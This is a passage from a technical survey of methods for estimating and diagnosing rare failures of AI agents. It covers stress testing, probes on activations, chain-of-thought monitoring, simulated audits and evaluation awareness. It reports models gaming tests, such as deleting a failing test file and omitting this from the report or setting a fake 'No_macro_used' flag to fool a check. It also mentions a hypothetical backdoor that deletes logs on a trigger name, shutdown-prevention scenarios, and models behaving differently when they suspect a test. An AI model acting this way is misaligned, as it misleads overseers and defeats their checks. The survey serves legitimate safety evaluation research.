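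Importance sampling can also miss routes to failure. If training makes only one route more common, the altered model may take another route less often than the original does. The estimate is then usually too low, and a rare run that takes the neglected route has an enormous weight. The observed weights can look stable until such a run appears. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend a training signal that is too broad over one that is too narrow. For example, to study an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, they suggest encouraging every delete command, whether or not the agent has the permissions. The harmless attempts waste some runs but do not bias the estimate.

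### Adaptive stress testing

An analyst who just wants to see how a system could fail can use adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely path to a failure. Engineers developed the method for aircraft collision avoidance. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The failure being searched for was a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

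A reinforcement learning program plays against the system under test. It controls the random events in the environment, such as sensor errors and the movements of the other aircraft, and learns which sequences lead to failure:

1. Reset the simulator.
2. Choose the next random events and advance the simulator by one step.
3. Add the logarithm of those events' probability to the reward.
4. Repeat until a failure occurs or time runs out. If there was no failure, subtract a penalty. In the version that *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes, the penalty is the distance by which the run missed a failure.
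5. Use the total reward to improve the next attempt.

The logarithms sum to the log probability of the whole path, so the failing run with the highest reward is the most likely one.

Many simulators do not let an outside program read or set their state. For these, the search program controls only the seed of the random number generator at each step. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) explains that the same sequence of seeds always produces the same run, so the program can return to any earlier point by resetting the simulator and replaying the seeds. The simulator must still report whether a failure has occurred and how likely the last step was. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes a method that needs only two commands, one that resets the simulator and one that advances it.

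To return to step 80, the simulator has to replay 80 steps, which takes time that a checkpoint would save. Seeds are also hard to search because similar seeds produce unrelated events. The search program can learn that a certain opening is promising, but it cannot make the next event a bit worse by slightly adjusting a seed.

The method found several kinds of near collision, which its developers reported to the ACAS X team. They also searched for encounters that ACAS X handled badly and the existing system, TCAS, handled well. The results contributed to the certification case for ACAS X.

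With an AI agent, the search program could control tool errors, users' replies and the model's sampling. The version that controls random seeds would need runs to repeat exactly, which hosted models may not allow.

### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes estimating how likely rare events are from exploring what they look like. A method that does one well may not do the other well. If a search finds the most likely path to a failure, with probability 10⁻⁸, and 10,000 other paths have probability 10⁻¹⁰ each, the total probability of the failure is about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times that of the path found. The probability of a single path is therefore only a lower bound on the total, and a search that finds nothing gives no upper bound.

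The gap is especially wide for text. A model that gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.9 produces that exact transcript with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, yet it may do the same thing in different words almost every time. The probability of the most likely failing transcript is therefore a nearly useless estimate of how often the agent fails.

Dorman and colleagues use a method that serves both purposes. It cuts an existing text, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result so that texts with the rare property become more common. Reweighting then gives probabilities. They used it to find unusually hard-to-read texts from a small model trained on children's stories. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their token events, it worked for moderately rare ones but produced no examples of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵, even with 1.38 times as much computation as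 their own method.

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, search through runs of actual agents, including their tool calls. Their program, BOA, grows a tree in pieces of four tokens. It first spreads out over many different openings, then concentrates on branches that a judge model considers likely to become unsafe. When a branch contains a valid tool call, the environment executes it, and a new tree starts from the result. BOA drops branches that are much less probable than typical text of the same length. It then calculates a safety score:

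safety score = probability of the safe runs within the limit / probability of all runs within the limit.

Lin and colleagues tested four models on 72 prompts from a benchmark for agent safety, though their stated sampling quotas add up to only 48. The search found unsafe runs on prompts that the agent had passed in ordinary testing, which uses one run that always takes the most probable token. On the prompts where all four models had passed this test, Llama-3.1-70B had an average safety score of 0.88. The search averaged two to six minutes per prompt, depending on the model.

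A developer can read these runs and fix the problem, but the score is harder to interpret. The formula weights runs by probability, yet in the experiments the score is described as the fraction of explored runs that the judge considers safe. If this fraction is a simple count, it exaggerates the danger, because BOA searches for unsafe branches. The score also excludes everything below the probability limit, so it cannot be used to estimate one-in-a-million failures.

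### Forecasting rare behavior from smaller samples

A developer also needs to know how bad the worst of a million different requests will be after testing only a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for this at Anthropic. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. They then extrapolate from the highest values:

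1. Convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
3. Fit a straight line, which extreme value theory predicts for a broad class of distributions.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The factor is then 2/3, so the forecast probability is about 0.002 for the worst query in 10,000 and 0.017 for the worst in 100,000.

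Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sample size and model, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

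Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. The average error for the worst prompt was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that a model's choice in a questionnaire may differ from what it does as an agent.

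Many small risks can add up even if no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 10⁻⁵ probability of eliciting a bad answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

Angell and colleagues later combined this kind of forecast with importance sampling, which gave them the probability of any harmful answer instead of one fixed sentence. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, and the estimates from 30% of the rewordings predicted the worst cases among the rest fairly well. Rewording alone could change the probability enormously. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. (The first number is far too small to check with the 10,000 plain samples they used for comparison.)

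Both forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the tested ones. That assumption fails when an attacker changes tactics after each refusal, or when users start giving the model new kinds of work. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts during deployment, using the queries the model receives.

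## Reading the agent's internal state

Splitting requires a measure of danger, and some branching rules depend on what the agent has got wrong. Both would be easier to obtain if an analyst could see inside the agent. A reactor simulator reports the pressure in a pipe at every moment, and ADS-IDAC stores its simulated operators' beliefs as named variables, so a tree can branch on either. A neural network instead produces activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for each token. Laguna-XS.2, an open-weight model, produces 2,048 numbers at each of its 40 layers, or about 82,000 per token. There is no documentation of which of these numbers, if any, represent a particular belief, such as that a file listing is current.

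An analyst can save and restore all of these numbers without understanding any of them.

### Does anyone need to read it?

There is a good argument that nobody does. Let cₜ be the agent's context after step t (including any hidden reasoning), θ the model's weights, eₜ the rest of the state, such as the environment, and zₜ the activations. Apart from rounding, zₜ follows from cₜ and θ, so

P(success given cₜ, θ, eₜ) = P(success given cₜ, θ, eₜ, zₜ).

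An analyst who restores everything except the activations and draws fresh random numbers can estimate the probability of anything the agent might do, and adding the activations doesn't change that estimate. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* that a classifier that takes activations as input can't, in principle, do better than one that takes the text. Shen and colleagues used only continuations to find the step that ruined the matplotlib run.

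Customers of hosted models can't restore all of these things, but without the weights they can't read the activations either. The provider could solve the problem by running the continuations for them.

A stronger objection is that two agents with different weights can produce the same transcript and still behave differently later. Suppose fine-tuning (further training) has made an agent delete its logs whenever a certain customer's name appears. In 10,000 continuations without the name, it behaves exactly like the original model. The equation still holds, but the analyst has not tested a context that contains the name and has no way of guessing that it matters.

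Activations might help reveal an agent's internal state. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studied models that had learned to conceal a secret word. The researchers recovered the secret for most of the models by describing in words how their activations differed from the original model's. They could also recover the purpose of a model's fine-tuning before the model had written any tokens. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) states more generally that a monitor with access to activations can outperform one with only the transcript when the activations contain something that the input does not, such as a secret learned in fine-tuning.

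Reading the agent's internal state could also save compute. Shen and colleagues needed hundreds of continuations for each failed run, whereas the model computes its activations anyway. Rare failures need far more continuations, and a signal that rises several steps before the failure could help the analyst choose where to concentrate them. A signal from the transcript might work just as well, though, so activations would have to work better in practice to be worth using for this.

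A thousand continuations come without labels. An analyst can group them by what the agent did, but an agent may delete a file either because it trusts an old listing or because it ignores the rule about rechecking, and these causes need different fixes. The analyst can often tell the causes apart without reading the agent's internal state, by adding a note to the context that the listing is out of date and checking whether the deletions stop.

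### The agent's written reasoning

The obvious place to look for an agent's internal state is the text it writes before it acts. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes two properties of this text. Faithfulness concerns the link from the model's internal computation to its written reasoning. Monitorability concerns the link from that reasoning to an outside monitor, and depends on whether the monitor can use the text to catch bad behavior. A model could write an unfaithful account that still reveals a bad plan, or a faithful one that the monitor can't follow. Agents add further links from reasoning to action and from action to monitoring, and each can fail separately.

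The first link failed in Macar and colleagues' work on hints, where models adopted wrong answers from a hint without mentioning it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) adds that faithfulness depends on how such a cue reaches the model, so a model that is faithful with one prompt format may not be when the cue arrives in a tool output or file.

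Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes a case in which the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, writing in its reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported that all five tests passed and didn't mention the deletion. A monitor could have caught this by reading the reasoning, but not from the final report alone. In another case, the model was told not to use macros. It used them anyway and defined an unused variable, No_macro_used=True, apparently to fool an automatic check. It wrote nothing about how anyone would check its work.

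Written reasoning is useful only while models do much of their thinking in text. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines looped models, which do more of their thinking inside the network. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites a September 2026 *Fortune* article about reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses a new architecture that some safety experts fear makes models harder to control.

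### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. The simplest kind calculates

p = sigmoid(w · z + b),

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on examples with known outcomes. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5.

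Subhnil and colleagues tested probes on two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, as they worked on hard mathematics problems. They restarted each wrong solution from many points to classify the failure. Some wrong solutions were to problems that were out of the model's reach from the start. Others were near misses, which could still have succeeded at every point tested. The rest passed a point of no return, after which the success value never again rose above 0.1.

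A probe that predicted whether the final answer would be right reached an AUROC of 0.81 with both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The researchers had decided beforehand that a probe must beat the text classifier by 0.05 to count as using information in the activations, and this one did not. With the larger model, the probe rated 81% of the wrong solutions that had passed a point of no return as probably correct, compared with 47% of the near misses. A second probe, trained differently on the same activations, ranked these two kinds of failure in the opposite order, so an analyst could draw opposite conclusions from the same network depending on how the probe was trained.

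Finding the point of no return was harder still. It came late, at a median of 70% of the way through the solution for the smaller model and 75% for the larger, so a rule that always guesses a fixed fraction of the length does fairly well. A probe trained to find this step in the smaller model's solutions did not beat the rule in any of ten runs, although an average of five such probes did under one of two training setups. Another probe, trained to predict success values directly, had a larger average error than guessing zero at every step. These results don't rule out a better probe, because the labels came from only 4 to 16 continuations per checkpoint and may have been too noisy to learn from.

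### Predicting the task instead of the run

The method in *Doomed from the Start* for stopping hopeless runs early seems to give much better results. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.86 with a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.81 with a 1.7-billion-parameter model after one round of TextCraft, a crafting game. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the AUROC with the smaller model rose from 0.59 after one round to 0.90 after three.

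Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, explain how such a score can mislead. A coding agent solved one Django task in nine of ten attempts and a second Django task in one of ten. A predictor that ignores what happens in each run and gives it its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because all ten attempts get the same score. In a full benchmark, nearly all the pairs of one failure and one success that AUROC compares come from different tasks. With 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, only about 0.07% of the pairs came from the same task.

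Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then trained probes on the activations of two coding agents, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, comparing only attempts at the same task. The average AUROC was 0.513 for the first agent and 0.509 for the second. For Laguna-XS.2, the data were precise enough to rule out an AUROC of about 0.55 or more. Probes could identify the code repository almost perfectly from the same activations, but knowing the repository helps to predict how hard a task is, not which attempt at it will fail.

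The *Doomed from the Start* probes may still detect more than task difficulty. The paper's agents were small, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, using behavioral features from 17 models, found that weaker agents' failures were easier to predict. Among attempts at the same task, their AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Comparing attempts at the same TextCraft task would show whether the probes detect more than difficulty.

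A low score within a task may also mean that the outcome is still open. Suppose that after five turns, half of the runs have a success value of 0.6 and the other half 0.4. A probe that read these values perfectly would rank the first half above the second, yet its AUROC would be only 0.60, because 40% of the runs in each half would go against the ranking. A run's single outcome can't show whether the run was still undecided or the probe misread it, so telling these apart takes several continuations from the same point.

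The reason for the low score hardly matters when deciding whether to stop a run. In replays of recorded runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early stopping helped only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. Choosing easier tasks first solved up to 3.5 times as many tasks as taking them in turn.

### Finding the decisive step from activations

Several methods use activations to find the decisive step in a finished log. Most use the activations of a separate model that reads the log, since the agent's own are often unavailable. These activations depend only on the log and the separate model's weights, so they can't contain anything about the agent that the log leaves out. If the agent has a hidden disposition, the separate model can only infer it from the text.

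*ReCast* used Qwen3.5-27B as the reader and first checked the raw activations, where the decisive step barely stood out. Its similarity to the step before it, where 1 means that the two directions are identical, was 0.90 in the Who&When runs from automatically assembled teams and 0.77 in the Magentic-One runs. With text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a step's wording, the similarities were 0.83 and 0.52. Embeddings separated the decisive step better in most comparisons.

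ReCast therefore learns a new representation. It chooses the most informative layers, subtracts the average activations of successful runs, and trains an encoder to separate decisive steps from other steps. It found the exact step in 45.4% of the automatic teams' runs and 33.3% of the Magentic-One runs, compared with 39.8% and 24.1% for CHIEF. Its combined accuracy on both sets was 41.6%, below the 52.7% that Deng and colleagues' DeFA reached by reading the text with a different model. On another benchmark, AFTraj-2K, a text-based method called ASCon came within about one percentage point of ReCast. The training labels were also mostly judgments that language models agreed on, so the encoder partly learns to reproduce those models' judgments.

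Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested whether a probe on judges' activations could locate failures more accurately than the judges' prompted answers. They used seven small open-weight models on Who&When. For each model, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token of every step and took the highest-scoring step as the answer. When prompted, Qwen 2.5 7B found the right step in at most 14.3% of the automatic teams' runs, while the probe on its activations found it in 47.6%. On the Magentic-One runs, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%.

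Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. But the probe was trained on labeled examples and the prompted model was not, so some of the probe's accuracy may come from that training. The test sets were also small. The reported percentages are consistent with sets of 63 and 28 runs, so each run in the Magentic-One set counts for 3.6 percentage points. Larger models got similar or better results just by reading the log (GPT-5.6 Terra scored 52.4% and 35.7%), so the information was in the transcript and the small models were bad at using it.

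The researchers also tried to close the gap by intervening, with a method they call grafting:

1. Find attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that usually attend to the decisive step in the training examples.
2. Find the heads that contribute most to the answer the model gives.
3. On a new log, let the first group vote for a step, and add the winning step's direction to the output of the second group.

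Grafting raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on the automatic teams' runs from 14.3% to 30.2%. This is causal evidence about the judge, because grafting changes which step the judge names and leaves the agent's failed run unchanged.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues use activations to separate a cause from its consequences. Their method, SOAP, first gives every step a score S for how unusual its activations are, compared with a collection of failed runs that have no step labels. It then uses the reader's attention to estimate how much each later step depends on each earlier one, and calculates

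final score of step i = Sᵢ + γ × Bᵢ,

where Bᵢ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by their dependence on step i, and γ lies between 0 and 1. A wrong tool input thus gets some of the blame for the failed retries that follow it. With Qwen3.5-9B as the reader, SOAP found the exact step in 47.6% of the automatic teams' runs and 34.5% of the Magentic-One runs. ErrorProbe, which works from the text, scored 39.7% and 21.8% with the same model. This is better evidence that activations help than a comparison between different models. But SOAP chose its settings using labeled runs from the same benchmark, so it would need some labels before it could work on a new system.

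### Learning what success looks like

Labeled failures are scarce, while successful runs are plentiful. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, use only successful ones. Their method, OAT, works in four stages:

1. Average the last-layer activations over each step of a successful run, and compress them to 64 numbers.
2. Treat the steps as points on a continuous path, and train a small network to reconstruct the path from the request and the observed steps.
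3. Reconstruct a failed run in the same way, and score each step by the squared distance between its actual and reconstructed activations.
4. Flag the steps whose scores exceed a threshold, set so that about 20% of steps in successful runs would exceed it.

Yeh and colleagues used 103 successful and 88 failed runs from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for agents that call tools. In this test, the method used activations from the agent's own model, Qwen3.5-27B. Its AUROC for separating steps that contributed to the failure from other steps was 0.629. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged steps that were right with the share of faulty steps found, was 0.435. GPT-5, working from the text, had an F1 of only 0.181, which made it a weak baseline, since choosing a step at random scored 0.255. Isolation Forest, a standard outlier detector that looks at each step separately, scored 0.411, so modeling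 the path over time added little.

OAT also performed poorly on some benchmarks outside its original tests. In ReCast's comparison, it found the exact step in 9.7% of the automatic teams' runs, compared with 16.4% for random guessing, and in 5.2% of the Magentic-One runs, compared with 5.8% for guessing. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues got 16.7% and 10.1% with a different reader. OAT did much better on some other benchmarks, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the data.

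Part of the trouble may be that an unusual step is not always wrong. An agent that finds a clever shortcut departs from the normal path, while an agent that makes a common mistake may stay on it. The published version also can't give an early warning, because it records each step's position as a fraction of the whole run, and the run's length isn't known until it ends.

### Tracking concepts before a harmful action

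Laboratories also look for particular concepts in the activations and follow them through a transcript. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes work with three kinds of tools. A steering vector for a concept is a difference in activations, like the one Angell and colleagues used to make harmful answers more likely. A sparse autoencoder represents activations as a combination of many learned features, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate them. An activation verbalizer is a model that describes activations in English. In one kind, the natural language autoencoder, a second model reconstructs the activations from the description, and researchers train both models to make the reconstruction accurate.

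The closest thing to a time-resolved result comes from *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of part of the system card, which describes emotion vectors over the five actions before a destructive tool call. Activation of positive emotions rose from 0.25 to 0.6 standard deviations, while negative emotions and a vector for rigor fell below zero. When Anthropic artificially added the vectors, positive emotion made destructive calls about 4% more frequent, and negative emotion and rigor made them about 5–6% less frequent.

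The signal thus has some causal influence, but it would be a poor way to detect destructive actions. If the activations follow bell curves of equal width, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.66. A threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary actions would catch only about 15% of destructive ones.

The meaning of a feature can also change with its strength. *White-Box Interpretability* reports, according to the same third-party summary, that features for transgression promoted the harmful action at moderate strength but led the model to refuse at high strength. A branching rule based on such a feature therefore can't always treat higher values as more dangerous.

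The other cases in the card are harder to interpret. In one, Mythos Preview accidentally found the correct answers to its task and then chose a confidence interval that was "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it did so. When the model deleted the test file, the verbalizer produced phrases about a grader on roughly 10% of the tokens, though the model never mentioned grading in its text. The sparse autoencoder showed no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that the autoencoder was too small, but did not test whether this apparent awareness affected what the model did.

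Researchers have raised several doubts about verbalizers. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes text inversion, in which the verbalizer only rewrites the text near the chosen token. The system prompt in the deleted-test case mentioned a reward, so the phrases about grading might come partly from that prompt. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites evidence that the transcript alone is enough to solve existing verbalizer benchmarks, and that verbalizers often report their own knowledge instead of the target model's.

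*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that even when an experiment shows that an internal state differs between tests and real use, the state might represent the artificial style of test prompts rather than a belief about being tested. Similarly, activations that seem to represent an agent's belief that a listing is current might only track whether the word "current" appeared nearby.

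There is still some evidence of an early signal. In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a verbalizer applied to Gemma-3-27B during medical tasks described overtly unsafe requests as harmful before the model had decided whether to refuse. But a monitor could have flagged such requests from their text alone.

### A test for any reading

A reading is useful for failure analysis if it predicts success values better than the transcript alone, including on new tasks and models. To count as an explanation, it should also pass a causal test, in which changing the internal state changes the outcome in the expected direction.

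Success values make a fairer target than final outcomes because they don't punish a reading for later bad luck. If a method predicts q, the true value is V, and p̂ is the share of K continuations that succeed, then

expected (p̂ − q)² = (V − q)² + V(1 − V)/K.

The last term is sampling noise and is the same for every method, so an analyst can compare two methods over many checkpoints with only a few continuations at each. The analyst should compare them within tasks, so that neither method scores better just by detecting which tasks are hard.

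Methods that read an agent's internal state should also be compared with a strong method that uses only the transcript. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) found that failed runs of a coding agent, SWE-agent, tended to cycle through the same few kinds of action. A rule that flagged runs with a high rate of cycling was right 95.6% of the time, but about 83% of the SWE-agent runs in Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' collection failed. On a customer-service benchmark, successful and failed runs went through the same kinds of action in the same patterns and differed only in how often they did so. Despite these limits, a method that reads the agent's internal state should at least beat a rule this simple.

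| Reading | Better than the transcript? | New tasks or models? | Does changing it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe (Subhnil and colleagues) | Slightly, below the set margin | New problems, one model family | Not tested |
| Early probes on coding agents (Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues) | No clear signal within tasks | New tasks, two models | Not tested |
| *ReCast* | Better than several text methods, worse than DeFA | Yes, but a separate model reads the log | Not tested |
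| Probes and grafting (Zheng and colleagues) | Better than the same model's answers, not than larger models' | New runs from one benchmark | Changes only the judge's answer |
| OAT (Yeh and colleagues) | Mixed | Varies widely | Not tested |
| Emotion vectors (Anthropic) | Not compared | One model | Yes, by about 4–6% |

None of these readings passes the whole test, and only Subhnil and colleagues tried to predict success values from continuations. Their one partial success was a classifier that used a sparse version of the larger model's activations to distinguish problems beyond the model's ability from failures with a point of no return. It beat the best method without activations by 0.055, just over the margin. With the smaller model, the gain was 0.049, just under the margin. The classifier works only on completed failures, so it could help decide whether to retry but not when to interrupt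 a run.

Causal tests are possible in principle. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers copied the activations at one token of a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. On average, 17% of the copied states led Llama 3.1 8B to the right answer, compared with 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B. To run the same experiment on an agent, researchers would copy a state from a successful run into a failing one just before the decisive step, then measure the success value with and without the change.

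### Who can read what

A developer has the model's weights, hidden reasoning and earlier versions, so it can run continuations, train probes, alter activations and compare the model with its predecessor. Even with this access, developers have only a minimal ability to explain why a model made one decision and not another, according to an expert assessment that Touzet and colleagues quote.

Outside evaluators usually have much less access. Touzet and colleagues list evaluators' lack of access to weights as one reason AI risks are so uncertain. An evaluator with an ordinary customer account can restart an agent in a test environment and measure success values, subject to the limits on restoring hosted models. To use activations, the evaluator has to run the transcript through a separate open-weight model, whose activations can't reveal a disposition hidden in the agent's own weights.

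Temporary access to the weights would help, but developers train a verbalizer for one particular model, and an auditor is more likely to receive a fine-tuned copy. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* notes that training a new verbalizer for each copy would cost more than the audit, so it tests whether the original verbalizer still works on the copy. The success with secret words suggests that it often does, at least when the changes to the weights are small.

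A company that deploys an agent may have less access to the model than anyone else involved, but more access to the agent's records and environment. Even with a hosted model, it has the transcript, its own files and the real results of each action. It can count repeated actions, change the context to test whether the agent holds a suspected belief, and delay a deletion until someone has checked the backup. If it runs an open-weight model and has the expertise, it can do almost anything a developer can.

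## Whether simulated failures match those of deployed agents

Continuations measure an agent's chance of success in the environment where the analyst runs them. This is usually a test environment rather than the one customers use, because a test run on live systems could delete real data or email real people. Test environments replace parts of the real environment with substitutes, and each substitute can change the branch probabilities that the analyst is trying to measure.

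### Tools, users and websites that aren't real

The simplest substitute for a tool is a mock, a program that returns a prepared answer in the right format. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests customer-service agents with mocks. Tools that only look something up can stay live, while tools that change anything return synthetic responses. A batch of 100 trajectories takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the software to parse tool calls. The mocks leave out delays, side effects and data that persists between calls. In the disk-space example, a mock server would never be overloaded, so the late listings that accounted for 98% of the losses would look as safe as the early ones.

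A language model can imitate a tool more flexibly because it can answer calls that nobody prepared for. But it may invent a file, or bring back one that the agent just deleted, and the agent must then deal with an error that the real tool would not have produced.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how convincing simulated endings are on coding runs from OpenAI staff. A judge model was shown the real and simulated endings of a run and asked to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls, and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

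A simulated ending can look real to the judge and still be wrong. For example, a simulated listing that marks a file as unused when it is in use looks ordinary, and the judge cannot check it against the real disk. The original run also helps less when the new model acts differently from the old one, which is often when the analyst most needs a correct answer.

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person with a given identity and goal. It may explain its whole problem in one clear message, or accept an answer that a real customer would dispute. Either behavior hides mistakes that the agent would make with people who are vague or change their minds. There is little evidence on how closely simulated users match real ones. Williams and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by keeping the real user's messages and simulating only the model's next response. In preliminary experiments,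 simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates, but those estimates concern rates of bad responses, so the result is little evidence of whether the simulated users were realistic.

Copied websites are easier to control than live ones. WebArena, a benchmark from 2023, runs agents on its own copies of an online shop, a forum and other sites, so every run can start from the same data. During a run, a live site may log the agent out, change its layout or sell the last item to someone else. A tree built on the copy has no branches for these events unless the analyst adds them.

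### Petri, an auditor that can rewind

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, simulates both the tools and the user. A language model called the auditor starts from a seed, which is a short description of a scenario. It writes the target model's system prompt, invents the target's tools and their results, and plays the user. It can also roll the conversation back and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript. The current version, described in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, has more than 170 seeds and is a collaboration with the red team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

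Rollbacks produce a tree whose branches have no probabilities attached. The auditor typically goes back because its last attempt failed to provoke the behavior it was looking for, so the tree contains far more provocations than ordinary use would. Suppose the auditor words a request five ways and the target complies only with the fifth. This demonstrates a route to failure, much as adaptive stress testing does. To estimate the probability of that route, an analyst would have to sample the target's reply to the fifth wording many times and find out how often real users write anything similar.

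Simulated environments also tend to be distinguishable from real ones. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) describes 50 audits in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to fix code that could not pass its test and was told not to change the test. A judge model compared each transcript with real coding sessions and mistook the audit for the real one 4.6% of the time. This rose to 32.8% when the auditor could copy real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases.

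The extra realism did not significantly change how often the model cheated, which is mildly reassuring about earlier audits. But a judge could still spot the audit about two times in three, so the experiment can't show what the model would do if it were sure the task was real.

Some scenarios look like tests even when they include real resources. Kissane and colleagues tried one in which the model learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. The win rate stayed near 0% when they added only real resources, rose to 15.0% when they rewrote the scenario, and reached only 19.3% when they did both. The judge also found real conversations about harmful requests less believable than ordinary coding sessions, so a low score doesn't always mean that a scenario couldn't happen.

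Making simulations more realistic can also make failures harder to measure. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter for implausible auditor behavior and rewrote many seeds, which together lowered the rate at which Claude models recognized the tests by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that this was probably because the temptations now came later, among mundane material, and some models never noticed them. An analyst who counts runs where the model missed the temptation as good behavior will underestimate the branch probability. It is better to record separately whether the agent found the opportunity and what it did next.

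### When the agent suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is a problem for the whole tree because the model may act differently if it suspects a test. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model classified complete transcripts as tests or real use, and monitors searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and, separately, for remarks about grading or oversight.

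| Measure | Ordinary tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions grading or oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test (alignment tests only) | 1.20–26.80% | 0.018% |

The first row measures what the model could work out if asked, which is different from what it considers while working. The detector mostly relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. The other two rows miss any suspicion that the model doesn't write down.

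Some causal evidence suggests that a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behavior. In September 2025, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that the model voiced this suspicion about 13% of the time in an automated audit. When Anthropic suppressed internal features related to fake or suspicious content, the model voiced it less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness of being tested explained only part of its improvement.

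In an event tree, these effects multiply. Suppose a harm requires three bad decisions in a row, each with a probability of 0.2 in real use and 0.1 when the agent suspects a test. The true probability of harm is 0.2³ = 0.008, but if the agent always suspects a test, the tree gives 0.1³ = 0.001. A twofold error at each branch becomes an eightfold error in the result. Once the agent has written that the task looks artificial, the remark stays in its context, so the agent starts out suspicious in every continuation from a later checkpoint.

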